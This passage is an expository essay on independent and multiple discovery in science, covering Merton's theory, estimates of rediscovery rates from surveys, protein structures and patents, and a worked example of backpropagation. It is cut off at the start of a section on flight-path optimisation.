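# Independent reinvention and multiple discovery of machine learning ideas

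## What counts as an independent discovery?

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people reach the same result without help from one another. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) wrote of thousands of recorded cases. A well-known case in machine learning is backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks. If every paper, textbook, piece of software and memory of backpropagation vanished tonight, how long would it take someone to rediscover it?

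If a machine learning idea that several people had discovered were lost, someone would probably find it again. How soon would depend on who was looking, what they already knew and what other knowledge had been lost. Calling this an independent rediscovery would require some care, because two discoveries are rarely identical and their discoverers are rarely completely isolated from each other.

### The machine-learning terms

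A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a neural network, the weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The architecture is the arrangement of these parts, including how many layers there are, how wide they are, and how they connect. One example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Two models can share an architecture and behave quite differently because their weights differ.

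A model's weights are set by training rather than by hand. They start out random, so a new model gives useless answers. A training program runs the model on an example and compares its output with the desired output to compute the error, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error, lowering it if its entry is positive and raising it if its entry is negative. Each step replaces a weight w by w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is that weight's entry in the gradient and η is a small step size. The program repeats this a very large number of times.

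Computing the gradient is the most demanding part of training. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers, which takes roughly as much computation as running the model two more times. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the model again, measure how much the error changes, then restore the weight and repeat for the next. For a model with a billion weights, that means a billion extra runs for one small training step. Without backpropagation, or something about as efficient, nobody could train a network of that size in the usual way.

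Even so, training takes a lot of computation. In a plain network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model runs forward, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per weight for each piece of data. A model with a billion weights that learns from 20 billion pieces of text would therefore need 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would take almost four years, while a thousand chips performing a hundred trillion each would take twenty minutes. Hardware can therefore affect whether an idea looks any good, and someone who found the right algorithm on the slow machine might reasonably conclude that it was useless.

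### Multiples, singletons and priority

Merton used the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people make independently. A multiple is simultaneous if they work at about the same time, before any of their results are public. It is a later rediscovery if someone makes it years afterwards without knowing of the earlier work.

*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes both rediscovery and simultaneous discovery in the history of classifying semiregular tilings, which are patterns of regular polygons that cover a plane and look alike at every corner. Johannes Kepler had the classification in 1619. An obscure Frenchman, Paul Robin, published it in 1887, followed by the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. Whitty counts the last two as simultaneous. Under the stricter definition, they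 qualify only if Andreini had done the work before Sommerville's result came out, so the label can depend on dates that nobody recorded.

Priority means having been first, whether or not the work influenced anyone, and it can be worth very little. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, and algebraists put it to use almost at once. Peter Neumann later pointed out that most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. Whitty reports the mathematician Peter Cameron's guess that Jordan's result was not of much use until algebraists had a much larger classification theorem to combine it with. A method can be within reach, or even published, for decades before anyone has a use for it.

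A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team made, as far as anyone knows. Once a result is out, everyone else stops looking for it, so the record cannot show how many of them would have found it within the year. This led Merton to propose, in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* (a post on a University of Turku blog), that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including the ones that look like singletons. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke summarizes this view by calling singletons "merely forestalled multiples".

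The hypothesis that every discovery is potentially a multiple is hard to test, because any discovery made only once can be explained as one that others would have made if the first discoverer hadn't shared it. Discoveries that never reached other people are better evidence. Merton used the case of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death and were made again by other scientists. But historians notice such cases because someone repeated the discovery. An unpublished finding that nobody repeated could easily leave no trace.

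Merton was more careful in 1963, when he wrote that multiple discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians usually do not know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, so they cannot say how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on the missing number of searchers. Suppose each searcher independently has a 1 per cent chance of success in a year. With a hundred searchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 26 per cent. With five searchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent. The idea is equally hard to find in both cases, but the cases differ in rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone finds a given idea that is not available to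 them. The calculation does not hold for correlated search, in which teams tend to miss the same thing. A hundred teams that all share a mistaken assumption may be no more likely to succeed than five independent ones.

### How much the same, and how independent?

Isaac Newton began developing his version of calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and areas, in 1665 but left most of it unpublished for decades. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz began his in 1674 and published in 1684. Historians now generally credit both men with inventing calculus independently, which makes it perhaps the most famous multiple discovery, although it is debatable whether they invented quite the same thing or worked entirely independently.

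Newton pictured quantities flowing in time and started from their rates of change. Leibniz, if his notes are reliable, started by summing infinitely many small pieces, and he devised the dy and dx notation that students still use. Some historians call the two methods profoundly different, while others stress that a mathematician could translate either into the other. Someone who cares about the reasoning may well count two discoveries, even though someone who only wants to solve problems will see one.

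Newton and Leibniz knew something of each other's work. In 1676 the mathematician John Collins showed Leibniz some of Newton's papers. In 1849 an editor found, among Leibniz's manuscripts, extracts he had copied from a treatise by Newton that had circulated privately before it was published in 1704. Nobody knows whether he copied them in the 1670s or from the printed book. His notebooks support his independence, since they use differentials from 1675 and develop an approach of his own, but he also back-dated and altered some of his notes. The modern verdict that he discovered calculus independently looks reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much he owed to Newton, and it would be hard to prove that he owed nothing.

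It is hard to judge whether two discoveries are the same partly because the things being compared can be large. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery. Kuhn saw the quick and untidy arrival of the elements from which others soon built the theory, rather than a single discovery. Whitty suggests comparing smaller things, such as individual theorems. This helps, but even theorems may not match exactly. He describes what Leonid Levin found in Moscow as only roughly equivalent to the theorem that Stephen Cook proved in Toronto in 1971, a founding result about which problems are hard for computers.

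Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, define sameness by function instead. On their account two papers make the same discovery if both displace the same older work, as light bulbs displaced candles. They measure displacement from citations, with a score called the disruption index:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper and none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If those numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4, above the cut-off of 0.2 that Li and colleagues use to find multiples. Two high-scoring papers count as a multiple when they have the same most-cited reference. By this rule, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus of 1936 and Alan Turing's machines of 1937 are a multiple, since both reworked Kurt Gödel's results of 1931.

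That is a generous standard. To support it, Li and colleagues report that high-scoring papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent by chance. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and two papers can share one and have little else in common. Citation counts also don't show whether two discoveries were independent. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, for the structure of DNA in 1953, but Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

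The index's formula also has a weakness, which *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the formula treats every later paper that cites both as evidence of dependence on older work. This lowers the score, so a true multiple can disappear from the data. In an extreme case, a single missing citation moves the index from −1 to 1.

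For a lost algorithm, it still seems right to count two methods as the same when they do the same job, even if citations are a poor way to measure this. People who wanted their neural networks back would care whether the new method computed the whole gradient with about as much computation as the old one, not whose notation it used.

Independence is also a matter of degree. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for sums of powers, are a strong case. They appeared in Japan in 1712, in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki, and in Switzerland in 1713, in a posthumous work by Jacob Bernoulli. Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier, whose study Whitty cites, examined the possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures and judged the discoveries independent. A much weaker case is a theorem in algebra that Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved while they were at the same institution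 and in close touch.

Discoverers can be wrong about where they stand on this scale. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which a forgotten memory comes back and feels like a new idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis thought of numbering the tables in a textbook by the page they appeared on, then learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. He was virtually certain that he had the handbook in his office, and although he did not recall ever looking in it, he could not rule it out. Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that nerves transmit signals chemically, woke one night with the idea for the decisive experiment. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years before that night.

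Independence is the degree to which a discoverer worked without access to the earlier result or hints of it. Testimony can only partly establish this. It helps to ask whether the person had seen the method itself, seen part of it, or only heard that someone had such a method.

### Forgotten, secret and forbidden

Researchers can lack access to a method for different reasons, and how quickly they reinvent it may depend on the reason.

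An idea is forgotten if nobody knows it and anyone is free to look for it. Jordan's theorem was nearly forgotten in this sense, although copies of it remained on the shelves. Whoever finds a forgotten idea can publish it and let others join in, but perhaps nobody has a reason to start looking.

A method is secret if some people have it and others are free to look for it, as with Newton's calculus before 1684. Secrets tend to leak in part. The owners sell a product, boast or lose an employee to a rival, and outsiders learn at least that the method can be found. That knowledge may make reinvention quick but not very independent. If the owners hide even the method's existence, outsiders are no better off than if it had been forgotten.

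It is forbidden if the authorities punish the search itself. A ban reduces the number of searchers, and in the toy calculation above, cutting them from a hundred to five lowers the yearly chance of success from 63 per cent to 5. Those who carry on cannot easily compare notes or rent a large computer, and anyone who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet, so the next person may have to start from nothing. But a ban can also attract searchers by suggesting that there is something to find, since governments seldom outlaw something that does not work.

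A method could be both secret and forbidden, for example if a state kept it for its own laboratories and punished anyone else who looked for it. Evidence about how fast one kind of lost knowledge was rediscovered therefore applies to another kind only with some adjustment.

### What "today's mathematics and hardware" includes

In the thought experiment, the searcher has everything except the method. This includes calculus (with the chain rule for differentiating a function of a function), linear algebra, programming languages, present-day chips and data centres, huge stores of text and images, and many people trained to use them.

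Suppose every account of backpropagation vanished and someone tried to rediscover it. Whether they did so independently would depend partly on what else survived. Programmers today rarely derive gradients by hand, because software computes them with reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which is the same computation as backpropagation for any program built of differentiable steps. If that software survived, anyone could read the algorithm from the code, and little would have vanished. Control engineers have an equivalent technique, the adjoint method, which carries sensitivities backwards in time. If their textbooks survived, the searcher might need only to notice the resemblance. Language models trained on the missing accounts could recite them, so the experiment has to remove those models too. Even a chip designed to multiply enormous matrices would be a hint to anyone who wondered what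 it was for.

The largest open question concerns knowledge of feasibility, which means knowing that a result can be achieved without knowing how. In one version of the thought experiment, everyone remembers that people trained chatbots that worked, but nobody remembers the recipe. A laboratory could then assign a thousand people to the problem, and they would take each failure as evidence against the approach they had tried, not against the goal. In the other version, nobody remembers that a large neural network ever did anything useful. A few people might try the idea between other projects, and they would see each failure as a reason to stop. Rediscovery could take far longer in this second version, even with the same mathematics and machines.

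In a 1676 letter to Leibniz, Newton hid his account of fluxions, his name for rates of change, in a scrambled string of letters and numerals that nobody could have used. Leibniz could still tell from the letter that Newton had something worth hiding. By then Leibniz had much of his own version in his notebooks, and he published in 1684.

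## How often do researchers find the same thing independently?

Calculus appears on most lists of multiple discoveries. The classic list, published in 1922 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, contains 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton later worked with 264 cases, dating from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Simonton spent a decade searching by hand and found 1,434, the largest collection that Li and colleagues know of.

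Several people independently made the observation behind these lists, that different people make the same discovery independently. Merton named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had done so in the century or so before him, and complained that people kept rediscovering the idea without taking it any further. An obvious next step would be to work out how common multiple discoveries are, but the lists are little help with that.

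### Why a list gives no rate

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples (discoveries made independently more than once), but they didn't count all discoveries, so their list can't show how common multiples are. If the 148 came from a total of 200 notable discoveries, about three quarters of discoveries would be multiples, but if the total were 15,000, only about 1% would be. Simonton's list is almost ten times as long as theirs, but that may only be because he searched for longer.

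Merton nonetheless treated multiples as the normal pattern, and his account included genius. He proposed that a genius is someone whose discoveries, if lost, other people would eventually have made, but it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them all.

Lawyers have used the same evidence against the theory of patents. A patent is supposed to reward an inventor for something that others in the field would not have produced, which is why patent offices refuse inventions that are obvious to ordinary practitioners. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Mark Lemley (2011) argued that almost all significant inventions have two or more independent inventors. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and one historian lists eight inventors of the steamboat. On the usual theory, the US patent office, which issues 200,000 patents a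 year, should refuse most important inventions. Lemley suggests that patents might still be useful because inventors work faster when they fear losing the race for one.

He also has sensible explanations for why inventions coincide. For example, if batteries suddenly become cheaper and longer-lasting, several people will make portable versions of devices that used to need a wall socket.

But Lemley's evidence does not show how rare singletons are. He credits Ogburn and Thomas with finding that inventors rarely have an idea that nobody else develops, but their list contains only multiples, so it cannot support that. He also cites evidence that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. Those lawsuits may not be representative of patents in general, because companies sue over patents that are worth money and most patents never reach a court.

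Another objection is that many listed multiples were different results that people later put under one name. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics think some cases fit the label much better than others when examined closely. In one of Lemley's own examples, Thomas Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as the filament in a lamp that Sawyer and Man had already developed. In another, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton contributed a particular steam engine, not the concept of one. "The steam engine" therefore has many more inventors than the engine that Boulton and Watt built. This objection should shorten the lists, though nobody can say by how much.

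### Counting duplicate papers

Estimating the rate of independent discovery requires searching a whole population of research for duplicates. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts to do this in *How common is independent discovery?*

The earliest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who in the spring of 1966 asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said it had happened at least once and 16 per cent more than once. Those figures cover whole careers, which contain many projects. Hagstrom also asked how concerned they were about it happening to their current project, and 1.2 per cent replied that it already had. Clancy assumes that people are, on average, halfway through a project, which roughly doubles the figure to about 2.5 per cent per project.

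The answers are reasonably consistent. If a scientist has a 2.5 per cent chance of being beaten to a result on each project, it would take about 39 projects to reach a 63 per cent chance of this happening at least once. The main weakness is that each respondent decided what counted as the same result.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2020) had better records. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally submit a finished model to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The submissions therefore show when two teams were independently working on closely related proteins. Clancy reports that this happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

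This is probably the best estimate available, because researchers deposit nearly every protein model in the data bank, even when another team has published first. But 2.9 per cent may be too high for new algorithms. Structural biologists know which proteins have unknown shapes, so several teams can choose to work on the same one, whereas nobody can list the algorithms that are yet to be discovered.

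*Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2020) tracked new words in a field that applies evolutionary theory to disease. As Clancy describes the method, the researchers built a dictionary of technical words from papers published between 1991 and 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for words missing from it. These words usually marked concepts borrowed from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in at least one later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) first appeared in two or more papers in the same year.

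Some of those papers had an author in common, so Clancy guesses the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2 or 3 per cent. Painter and colleagues checked citations and co-authorship for 22 papers with simultaneous innovations and judged 19 of them independent, which suggests most such innovations are independent. Still, comparing two people's words doesn't reliably show whether they had the same idea.

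Michaël Bikard (2020) identified multiple discoveries from citation patterns. If scientists repeatedly cited two papers together inside one set of brackets, he took both to report the same discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The pairs look convincing because their papers have similar texts and often appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal.

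Bikard's collection can help to show what multiples look like, but not how common they are. Dividing 10,927 by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives about 0.04 per cent, but as Clancy explains, Bikard's method could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers that cited both were available in full. Nobody knows how many papers could have met these conditions. If one in ten could, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent, and if one in a hundred could, it would be nearly 4 per cent.

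Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, recently counted possible cases in machine learning, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a large annual machine learning conference. Huang used citations to compute a list of numbers for each paper that roughly describes the work that followed from it, then looked for pairs of papers from the same year with no shared authors and nearly matching numbers. This search found 483,809 pairs. After Huang removed papers with fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers and those that did not belong to a clear topic, 162 pairs remained. Both papers were on the same topic in only four of these pairs.

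Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. This may be right, but Huang's explanation suggests that the study may have missed some cases. AI researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so whoever comes second often sees the first paper in time to cite it. Huang's check accepts a pair as genuine only if neither paper cites the other, so it would reject a pair in which one team made the discovery independently and then cited the other out of courtesy. Huang also left out all citations from outside the conference.

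The comparison with physics may not be quite fair either. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, which Huang uses for the comparison, defines simultaneous breakthroughs more broadly and includes cases where several papers by the same authors together make up one breakthrough. AI researchers may well find the same things as often as physicists do but leave less evidence of it in their citations.

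### Counting duplicate patents

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided who had invented it first in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012. Even if every decision involved independent invention, only about 0.02 per cent of applications had a simultaneous rival.

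This is less than a hundredth of the rate for proteins. An interference required both inventors to apply for a patent and the office to notice that their claims overlapped, so the count must have missed many duplicates. But Lemley's description would fit the average patent only if the count had missed almost all of them. He was writing about steam engines and telephones, and most patents cover much smaller inventions.

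Interferences also only concern people who invented something at about the same time. For later reinvention, a better source is applications that examiners rejected because somebody already had the idea. Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later used just over 200,000 of them, or 14 per cent, to reject applications from 2008 to 2017 as not new.

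Many of those later applicants had not reinvented the whole invention but had claimed too much, and they could still get a patent by claiming less. To allow for this, Clancy uses figures from Frakes and Wasserman (2014), who followed 1.4 million applications. Examiners rejected 56 per cent of these for lack of novelty at some stage, but only 32 per cent failed in the end, for any reason. If every failure was due to lack of novelty, then 32/56, or 57 per cent, of the applications rejected on that ground eventually failed. Taking 57 per cent of the 14 per cent implies that at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

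Clancy rightly puts little weight on this number. It is too high if some applicants had read the earlier patent and tried to get around it. It could also be too low, because inventors who find the earlier patent in a search usually give up without applying.

A change at the US patent office provides some evidence of how much duplication comes from not knowing about earlier work. The office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, and then began publishing most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that this reduced the number of new applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent, so most of the overlap continued even when inventors could have looked up the earlier application.

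### From simultaneous discovery to rediscovery

Most of these figures describe people working at the same time, so they don't measure how long someone else would take to find an idea if the only person who had it gave up on it.

Clancy calculates an idea's rediscovery rate, p, as the yearly chance that someone else would publish the result if the original researcher dropped the project. If a project takes a year, and there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else publishes the result in that time, then p is also 2 to 3 per cent, because the other people who might publish it are still there after the researcher stops.

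The chance that nobody finds the idea in a given year is 1 − p. For the idea to stay lost for T years, this has to happen T times in a row, so the chance is:

P(still lost after T years) = (1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose a discoverer abandons an idea, and the chance that someone else finds it in any given year, p, is 2 per cent. The chance that the idea is still lost after 20 years is then 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. If p is 3 per cent, that chance is 54 per cent.

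It can be easier to think in terms of a half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that someone has found the idea. Setting the formula equal to one half gives ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). The table compares four values of p.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Basis | Half-life | Still lost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | Clancy's low case | 693 years | 98 per cent |
| 0.8 per cent | Rejected patent applications | 86 years | 85 per cent |
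| 2.5 per cent | Hagstrom's survey, close to the protein rate | 27 years | 60 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Clancy's illustration of an important idea | 6.6 years | 12 per cent |

Half of the ideas would take longer than the half-life to appear, and some could take much longer. Even at 10 per cent a year, one idea in ten would still be missing after about 22 years.

The length of the project also affects the estimate. If the research takes two years and the chance that someone else publishes first is still 2 to 3 per cent over the whole period, the yearly rate is about half as large. The chance that the idea is still lost after 20 years then rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

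### Does the rate stay the same?

The formula assumes that p is constant, which Clancy admits may be wrong. Ideas can become easier to find as people learn more about related subjects. If p starts at 2 per cent and rises by one percentage point each year, the chance that the idea is still lost after 20 years is about 8 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if p stays at 2 per cent.

But an idea can also become harder to find, if the people who might have found it move on to other things. If p starts at 2 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance that the idea is still lost after 20 years is 84 per cent. By then p is so small that the chance that nobody ever finds the idea is 82 per cent. Both examples start from the same measured rate, so we couldn't choose between them even with a good estimate of how often scientists beat each other to results today.

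The better evidence on how often researchers find the same thing independently comes from periods when war or politics kept scientists from reading each other's work. Ordinary papers and patents do not help much, because people stop looking for a result once it is public.

### Are some ideas easier to find than others?

The formula also uses one value of p for every idea. If all ideas were equally easy to find, the number of discoverers per idea should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at the same average rate. With an average of one discoverer per idea, 37 per cent of ideas would have no discoverer, 37 per cent one and 18 per cent two. Fewer than one in 250 would have five or more.

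The Poisson distribution, which Merton's theory used, does not fit the data. Li and colleagues compared it with Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, 880 multiple discoveries from the Protein Data Bank and 624 that they had identified themselves. In all four collections, a few ideas had far more discoverers than the distribution predicts. Better documentation of famous cases could explain this in the historical lists, but it is a less likely explanation for the proteins.

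Li and colleagues interpret their results as supporting Merton's main claim that discoveries are inevitable. That seems fair for the most popular ideas, but a long-tailed distribution is evidence against the claim for the rest. If a few ideas attract many people, the typical idea attracts fewer than the average suggests.

Suppose that 90 per cent of ideas have a rediscovery rate of 1 per cent a year and the other 10 per cent have a rate of 16 per cent. The average is 2.5 per cent, as before. After 20 years, 74 per cent of all the ideas would not have been rediscovered, compared with 60 per cent if they all had the average rate. The figure for the ideas with the higher rate would be only 3 per cent.

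One likely reason many groups pursue the same idea is that they can see in advance that it will be important. The best evidence again comes from proteins. In another paper, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Clancy reports that more groups worked on the proteins with higher predictions. The most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

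Other, weaker evidence agrees with this. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that someone had beaten them to a result, even after he allowed for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that valuable patents, such as those whose owners kept paying the renewal fees, were more likely to block a later application. But citations and fees come after the discovery, so these comparisons cannot show that anyone recognised its importance beforehand. Valuable patents may also block more applications simply because examiners know them better.

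If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody has rediscovered it after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy uses the 10 per cent as an illustration, not a measurement, but a rate near it would explain why lists of multiple discoveries contain so many famous ones when the measured rates are so low. The discoveries that compilers have heard of are mostly ones that many people were trying to make.

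Clancy concludes that major advances in science and technology would fairly safely be found by someone else if their discoverers had missed them, but minor ones might not be. If a typical paper or patent were erased from history, he thinks it is quite plausible that nobody would reproduce it within two decades. This usually would not matter much, because typical papers and patents are not very influential. He considers an idea truly fragile when its importance becomes clear only after it is discovered. Few people look for such ideas, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a very long time before another succeeds.

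Funders also affect how many people work on a problem. They dislike duplication, and Merton warned that if they supported only one or two teams per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable". He accepted that duplication might be wasteful for routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously will solve. For basic problems, he thought two or three independent attempts might be well worth the money.

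### Mendel and the singletons

If some important ideas attract almost no searchers, there should be important singletons, discoveries that only one person or group makes. *Final Multiple Discovery* lists the failure to account for singletons among the objections raised by Merton's critics. Lemley accepts that a few exist and says they often come from an accident or an experimental error. This fits Clancy's account quite well, since an accident can lead someone to a result that nobody was looking for.

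It is hard to show that a discovery is a true singleton unless other scientists overlooked its publication for a long time while they kept working on the same problem, as sometimes happens.

The best-known example is the work of Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno who spent years crossing pea plants. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds, but in the next generation about a quarter of the seeds were wrinkled again. He inferred that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them. He published this in 1866, but very few people paid attention. In 1900, three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, published similar results within a few months of each other.

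Mendel's discovery would have looked like a singleton to anyone who knew about it in 1899, but it became a multiple in 1900, when three other people reported the same finding. If biologists had recognised its importance in 1866, they would have built on it immediately, and nobody would have known that those three could have made it on their own.

Even the rediscovery of Mendel's work in 1900 is not a clear example of independent discovery. De Vries and Correns had both read Mendel's paper before they published, and historians disagree about how much each had worked out by then and how well Tschermak understood his own results. Some historians also argue that Mendel was mainly interested in what happens when plants hybridise, and that the botanists of 1900 turned his paper into a general theory of heredity. If so, this is also partly a case of people later giving different results the same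 name.

Taken at face value, Mendel's case also counts against a constant rediscovery rate. At 2.5 per cent a year, an idea has a 42 per cent chance of going 34 years without being rediscovered, so the long wait is unremarkable. But the chance of three independent rediscoveries in one particular year would be about three in a million. The rate had probably risen a great deal by 1900. By then, biologists had described chromosomes and cell division, and more of them were studying heredity by crossing plants.

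## Who discovered backpropagation, and how does it work?

Backpropagation was discovered by several people over about 25 years, whereas Mendel's three rediscoverers all published in one year. Its discoverers were working on flight paths, rounding errors, chemical plants and the human mind, and several were not thinking about neural networks. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation, the family of methods to which backpropagation belongs, perhaps "one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature". To judge whether these people found the same thing, it helps to work through the algorithm once, and two weights are enough.

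### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. The hidden unit sits between the input and the output, so the training data do not specify what its value should be.

h = sigmoid(w₁x)

y = w₂h

E = (y − t)² / 2

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number a into one between 0 and 1. The target t is the output the network should give, and E is the error. Let x = 1, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 and t = 0.

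The forward pass is an ordinary run of the network. Since w₁x = 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, h = 0.5. Then y = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and E = 1² / 2 = 0.5. The program stores h and y for the backward pass.

The backward pass starts at the error, E, and works towards the input. Each step computes how much E would change per unit of change in one quantity.

1. For the output, ∂E/∂y = y − t = 1.
2. For the second weight, y changes by h per unit of change in w₂, so ∂E/∂w₂ = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
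3. For the hidden unit, y changes by w₂ per unit of change in h, so ∂E/∂h = 1 × 2 = 2.
4. For the first weight, the slope of the sigmoid is h(1 − h) = 0.25 and x is 1, so ∂E/∂w₁ = 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

The gradient is therefore 0.5 for each weight. Steps 2 and 3 both reuse the 1 from step 1, and step 4 reuses the 2 from step 3. Step 2 and the slope of the sigmoid both use the stored value of h.

Changing a weight by hand gives the same answer. Raising w₁ from 0 to 0.01 raises the error from 0.5 to about 0.50501, or about 0.501 per unit of change in the weight. If the training program takes a step of size 0.1, it lowers each weight by 0.05 and the error falls to about 0.452.

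### Where the saving comes from

Estimating a gradient by changing one weight at a time takes one run of the network per weight, plus one to measure the original error. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski trained in the mid-1980s to read English text aloud, had 18,629 weights, so a single gradient would have needed 18,630 runs. Backpropagation needs only about as much computation as three runs, roughly 6,000 times less.

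In a larger network, one value usually feeds into several later ones, and the backward pass adds up their contributions:

∂E/∂uⱼ = Σᵢ (∂E/∂uᵢ)(∂uᵢ/∂uⱼ)

Here uⱼ is any value in the network, and the sum covers every value uᵢ that the network computes directly from uⱼ. Because the program works backwards, it has already computed each ∂E/∂uᵢ when it reaches uⱼ. As *Backpropagation in the Simply Typed Lambda-calculus with Linear Negation* (2019) explains, the backward phase visits each step of the original calculation exactly once and does a constant amount of work per step. The total work therefore grows in proportion to the size of the calculation, however many inputs it has.

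The mathematician Andreas Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the bound for any function with a single output:

cost of the gradient ≤ ω × cost of the function

The constant ω depends on the computer and on which operations one counts, but not on the number of weights. If a calculation uses only additions and multiplications, and one counts only the multiplications, ω is exactly 3, because the product a × b takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for each factor. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called it a common misconception that a function of n variables and its gradient take n + 1 times as much computation as the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5, provided that the programmer takes care with the quantities shared by the function and its gradient.

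The chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, supplies every step of backpropagation but not the order of the steps. One could also apply the rule by tracing every route from a weight to the error, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding the products. Griewank notes that the effort of doing this typically grows exponentially with depth. A fully connected network with one input, ten successive layers of ten units each and one output has only 920 connections, but ten billion routes from input to output. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, describes backpropagation as the efficient way, among many possible ones, of applying the chain rule to a big network.

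Backpropagation saves computation but uses more memory, since the program must keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them. Programmers can reduce the memory needed by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest, which is known as checkpointing. The saving in computation also depends on having one output. A function with m outputs can take m times as much computation to differentiate, but training avoids this by reducing everything to a single error.

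### Flight paths, 1960 to 1962

An aircraft's flight has much the same structure as a network. The aircraft's height and speed at each moment depend on its height and speed just before and on the settings of the controls. A change to an early setting affects everything after it, like a change to a weight in an early layer. To find the best flight, an engineer has to know how much each setting contributed to the outcome.

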